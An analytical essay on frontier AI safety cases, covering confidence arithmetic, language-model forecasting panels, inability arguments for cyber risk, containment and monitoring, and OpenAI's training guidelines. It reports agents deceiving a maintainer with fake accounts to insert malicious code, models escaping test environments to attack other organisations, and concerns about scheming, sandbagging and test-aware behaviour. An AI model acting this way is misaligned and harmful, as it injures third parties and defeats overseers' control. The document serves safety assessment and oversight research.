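A complete safety case has many more than seven components. With 30, each would need about 99.8% confidence. Barrett and colleagues reasonably doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims like "the company will really shut the system down".

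Both methods assume that every component must hold for the conclusion to hold. The product method also assumes that the components are independent, which they seldom are, since the same budget and managers affect detection, revision and shutdown. The sum of doubts does not require independence, though Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it does. The chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however they are related, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends the sum as a cautious bound. If a reviewer knows only that each of the seven components has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 65%, if no two can fail together, to 95%, if they all fail together.

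Separate lines of support can raise confidence in a claim. Suppose either of two arguments would be enough to establish a claim, and each has an 80% chance of being sound. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as low as 80%. Two suites of capture-the-flag challenges scored against the same group of apprentices are only partly independent, because a mistake in the apprentices' baseline would undermine both. A randomised trial with its own control group would add more support than a second suite. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method that treats claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

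The arithmetic also lets a developer raise the score by deleting side-claims, because every assumption an author writes down lowers the total. The repaired step above would score worse than the original, which stated almost nothing that a reviewer could doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the corrections are subjective. Both groups consider the figures useful for comparisons and "what if" questions but not as absolute measures of confidence. Even comparisons are safest within one fixed argument, where they can show which doubt is most worth resolving. Of 19 practitioners whom researchers interviewed about safety cases, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

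### Language models as a panel of experts

The probabilities at the bottom of the tree usually have to come from expert judgement. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts make separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of experts, so they used 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini and assigned them 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points.

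Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Its answers were also less extreme. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill, since a forecaster who gave every question the same average probability could be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Panel members tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

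The panel then estimated the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters would hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the defeater that a scheming model might get around fine-tuning, was 19%. If these figures are accurate and the defeaters are independent, the chance that none of the eight holds is about 0.03%. However, the estimates apply to an unfinished template, and Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters in a real case. It is also unclear what the panel was estimating, because a defeater such as "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no date or rule for deciding the answer. Metaculus questions have both, so success on them is weak evidence of accuracy on the defeaters.

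When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process, the estimates varied by only four to seven points. The method is therefore repeatable, which outside reviewers will want, but one model can make the same mistake every time. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea with stronger models and found that the choice of model matters more than the roles. On one set of cyber risk questions, estimates from different roles on the same model initially differed by 2.4 points, and estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel exchanged views, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4. A panel of fifty copies of one model is therefore much less diverse than it appears, even with 40 different roles.

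Lorenz and Fritz's other results are more encouraging. Their panels predicted AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and for the two leading models they tried, the predictions' correlation with the real scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. On separate questions about malware, a GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one human panel on average, while two human panels differed by 16.6. The models did worst at open-ended counts and at estimates far from known cases, and the ranges they gave contained the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time. A developer could reasonably use several different models to prepare or challenge a human panel's estimates, but judging whether a company would give up revenue in an emergency still requires people who know the company.

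### Late arguments, thin hazard analysis and "paper safety"

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for starting too late and for mostly arguing that a finished system is safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. They propose that the argument for each hazard cover development, deployment and the period after release. For the cyber template, this could mean including evidence about whether the developer filtered attack code out of the training data. This evidence would be useful even in an inability argument because it doesn't depend on the same test scores as the rest of the argument, although a model that is good at ordinary programming may learn to attack software anyway.

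They also find the hazard analysis thin. Safety engineers first identify what could cause harm, then remove the hazards they can and reduce the others. A named person accepts whatever risk remains. The cyber template starts with a list of risk models and then moves to tests. Goemans and colleagues mention two standard methods of hazard analysis, but only for dividing AI risk as a whole into areas such as cyber and biological weapons. The template also doesn't specify who accepts an unanswered defeater, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for that person's name.

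A safety case without this work behind it may become what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see the same concern in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's preference for risk reports. They accept that writers on AI safety cases don't intend to produce such documents and that these writers' testing methods are rigorous. The danger has grown since 2024, because a language model can now produce a tidy argument that nobody at the company understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that the person who approves a deployment show that they can explain the case, reason from it, predict with it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. A reviewer can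 already do a simple version by picking a side-claim and asking the executive what would happen if it were false.

Goemans and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wanted to put an existing argument in writing, said that some of the template's claims could turn out to be false, and did not think anyone could yet write a complete safety case for a frontier model. The objections about timing and hazard analysis therefore apply mainly to a developer who presents the filled-in template as a full safety case. The objection to C2.2 applies to the template itself, because novel cyberattacks are within its stated scope. The claim of "no risk" was also stronger than necessary, since Goemans and colleagues explain the step by saying only that monitoring should keep the risk from becoming unacceptable.

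## Reusing the template for other risks and stronger models

An inability argument can hold for one risk and fail for another in the same model, so a developer reusing the template has to assess each risk separately. AISI advised in 2024 that how far to trust the argument depends on how close the model's scores are to a danger threshold. A model that trails the apprentices by seven points might catch up once testers find a better prompt, while one that trails by sixty probably won't. A developer should therefore check whether correcting for the largest plausible test error would put the model past the threshold. If it would, the developer needs to add another argument to the safety case before release.

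The most capable models have reached that point on cyber risk. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without their cyber safeguards, and both solved Zero Energy, one of its cyber tests. The developer of such a model would struggle to show that a data analyst gains nothing from it.

The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Developers of open-weight models depend most on inability arguments, because users can remove safeguards.

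Inability arguments are still used for other risks. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If so, the risk may not stay low after the next large gain in capability.

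### Agents that attack without an attacker

The template's risk models all begin with a human who wants to do harm. In July 2026, during AISI's own cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but no real-world harm resulted, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) notes that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. This was the worst of the 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents that *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) counted in tests involving real outside systems.

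OpenAI had a similar failure. Its models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives about weak security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

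None of this fits a claim about uplift, because AISI's testers did not want to attack the maintainer and the agent did not raise them to a higher skill tier. A developer can fix the list of risk models by adding the agent itself as a threat actor, with any third party it can reach as the target. But the evidence then has to change too, because capture-the-flag scores measure what a model can do when asked, and this risk also depends on how often the model does harmful things nobody asked for.

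Such a rate is hard to bound by testing. If an agent takes no unsanctioned action in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). At a million runs a year, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 incidents. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and the model would have to behave the same way in tests as in use. A developer will therefore need to argue that containment and monitoring limit the damage, instead of relying on an inability argument.

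Containment also makes the ordinary tests harder to interpret. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and the template's elicitation claim requires that kind of realism. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. These precautions look sensible, but an agent that fails a task under tighter controls might have succeeded with an attacker's freedom, so anyone who cites a low score has to explain what difference the controls made.

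### Attacks that need no extra skill

The template's other gap, the number of attacks, matters more now that agents can run many attempts cheaply. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds.

The template is mostly about the last factor. As an invented example, suppose 500 criminals each make four attempts a year and succeed 1% of the time, for 20 successful attacks a year. If an agent succeeds half as often but lets each criminal make 40 attempts, the total rises to 100. The agent would pass the test because it scores below the human baseline, even though successful attacks rose fivefold.

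A developer could add a claim that the system will not raise the yearly number of successful attacks by more than a stated amount. The evidence would have to cover the cost of an attempt, the number of people likely to try, and how defenders cope with large numbers of mediocre attacks. Usage limits on each account would help, though an attacker can open several accounts. Such limits are a safeguard, so they can't support an inability claim, and they don't apply to a model running on the attacker's own computers.

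### What to keep and what to replace

Developers can keep most of the template's structure when they assess a different risk from a weak model, but they need to change its contents. The existing contents are still useful for assessing cyber risk from a strong model, but developers can no longer use the main argument, which is that the model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities.

| Part of the template | Different risk, weak model | Cyber risk, strong model |
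|---|---|---|
| Risk models | Replace the attackers, methods and targets | Keep; add autonomous agents and attack volume |
| Proxy tasks | Replace | Keep, to show which safeguards the model needs |
| Human baselines | Measure again on the new tasks | Add the effort needed to defeat the safeguards |
| Elicitation and sandbagging | Keep | Keep, and test the safeguards as hard as the model |
| "No risk" from novel attacks | Replace with a limit on harm | Replace with a limit on harm |

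*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), covers much of what the right-hand column requires. Like the cyber template, it concerns uplift, but it assumes that the model can help with serious harm. A hypothetical developer hires red-teamers to get past the safeguards, records how much effort that takes, and enters the result in a numerical model that estimates how much the extra effort would deter misuse. The developer can update the estimate during deployment as people find new ways around the safeguards, and respond if the risk rises. The argument is weakest where it uses red-teamers to predict what real attackers would do, since real attackers may be more patient or may copy a method that someone else has posted online.

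Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, took a broader approach. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses the same notation as the cyber template, which it credits with making capability tests a central part of the argument. Its complaint is that earlier templates cover too few kinds of claim, argument and evidence. It therefore adds a classification of all three, along with patterns for four recurring situations:

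- testing reveals capabilities that nobody specified in advance;
- no correct answer exists to compare the system with;
- the model keeps changing after release;
- a decision depends on a risk threshold.

The third of these is a practical problem for any organisation that builds on another company's model, because the supplier may update the model after the organisation has finished its safety case. For the second, the CSIRO researchers suggest comparing the AI with the people or software it replaces. How much this comparison reassures depends on how safe the older system was, and they note that many of those systems were never formally certified. Developers of downloadable models should be especially careful with this argument, because being no more capable than a model already on sale is a weak defence if that model has safeguards and the new one will soon have none.

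The CSIRO team's case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. It may show that the format is useful in ordinary administration, but it can't show whether the patterns would work against a determined attacker.

The RobotCorp case comes from 2026 work by Barrett and colleagues on decision-makers' understanding. RobotCorp is a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, and it wants a frontier AI agent to write its product code. The case borrows from Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and the outside review of it. It uses DeepMind's argument as a component, much as an aircraft maker might use an engine supplier's safety evidence.

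Barrett and colleagues withdrew one justification for human oversight that they had inherited from the borrowed argument, and questioned the claim that someone could take the agent down in time. The response might be slow, the model might become more capable while the safety case was still in force, and faulty code might already be inside robots that customers had bought, where taking down the agent would not remove it. Their safety case also adds a search for "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. The cyber template's rule that every claim is either true or false would be a good candidate.

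### Citation, adaptation and use

These papers show that researchers read the cyber template and build on it, but neither involved a developer relying on it for a real decision to release a model. The CSIRO paper discusses the template as earlier work. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper rewrote one of its branches using invented numbers.

DeepMind's scheming case concerns a real model, so developers can publish inability arguments if they choose. But it does not test the cyber template, because its threats and evidence are different. Barrett and colleagues say that companies building on frontier models would benefit from component safety cases, but that the models' developers do not currently make them available. A developer might have filled in the cyber template privately, but outsiders could not learn much from that because they could not check the choice of tasks or see which defeaters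 the developer had left unanswered.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI has taken up the idea of safety cases for an earlier stage, model training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI announced a pause in training its newest models at about the same time, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

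A fuller Chinese account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the documentation should cover. Developers check training data, fix any tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and look for signs that the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. They isolate the training environment, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor the agents live. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline, the affected run pauses automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

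Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

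The dissent report addresses well the worry that a team will only look for evidence in its own favour. But its author works with the people whose argument it criticises, and has no veto. The employees who warned OpenAI about security before its models escaped had also objected in writing, by email, and executives ignored them. The new rules improve on this by requiring someone to reply, though the reply can still be that the schedule comes first. The head of safety's veto is a stronger protection, provided that person can use it without being punished for it later.

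Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed soon afterwards, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals has left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns in ways that used to be normal. This is one side of a dispute, but written dissent is of little use if the staff writing it are afraid to speak freely.

The same letter shows a link with AISI through Jasmine Wang, who led a team there before returning to OpenAI in 2025, where she co-led the safety cases programme. She could have brought AISI's ideas with her, but her career doesn't establish that OpenAI used the templates. The guidelines differ from the cyber template because they rely on training, containment and monitoring to argue that a capable model will not cause harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the same layered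 approach from research to public release.

### Risk reports as an alternative

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that companies should be asked to publish risk reports rather than safety cases. A risk report gathers the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a company poses and describes the main problems with its precautions. In a safety case, the company has to argue that the risk is low. If a company in a hurry can't honestly show that, requiring a safety case encourages it to write a bad one, whereas in a risk report it could state that the risk is high.

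The best reply is that a company can describe a high risk accurately and then deploy the model anyway. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues intended, and makes a claim that the developer can fail to support. Changing the format also doesn't solve the problem of weak evidence. METR agreed with the overall conclusion of Anthropic's risk report but called the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

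Greenblatt's objection is strongest for models too capable for inability arguments, because the evidence for safeguards is still immature. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. For these models, publishing a risk estimate is probably more honest than presenting an argument for safety that looks finished. A developer can also combine the two. OpenAI's dissent report is in effect a small risk report attached to a safety case, and it would be more useful if outsiders could read it. As 卜 describes the guidelines, OpenAI promises to publish the findings of serious incident investigations, while the safety cases go to internal oversight bodies and auditors.

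### AISI's programme and Parliament's demands

An April 2026 archived copy of AISI's safety-case page listed nothing later than February 2025. AISI's recent publications deal more with securing tests, investigating incidents and monitoring agents. This work is still relevant to safety cases, because a developer who can no longer argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities needs this kind of evidence.

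The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks now appear during development. AISI wants to help industry establish better practices that could later inform formal standards. It says it is not seeking to impose requirements, so developers do not have to use its templates.

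The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants more than voluntary cooperation. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the absence of safety evidence before release, the lack of independent checks on companies' claims, and missing definitions of acceptable risk. The report's summary does not specify a format for the evidence, but a completed safety case would be one way to supply it. The committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. The government's decision would give developers the standard that AISI left out of the template's top claim.
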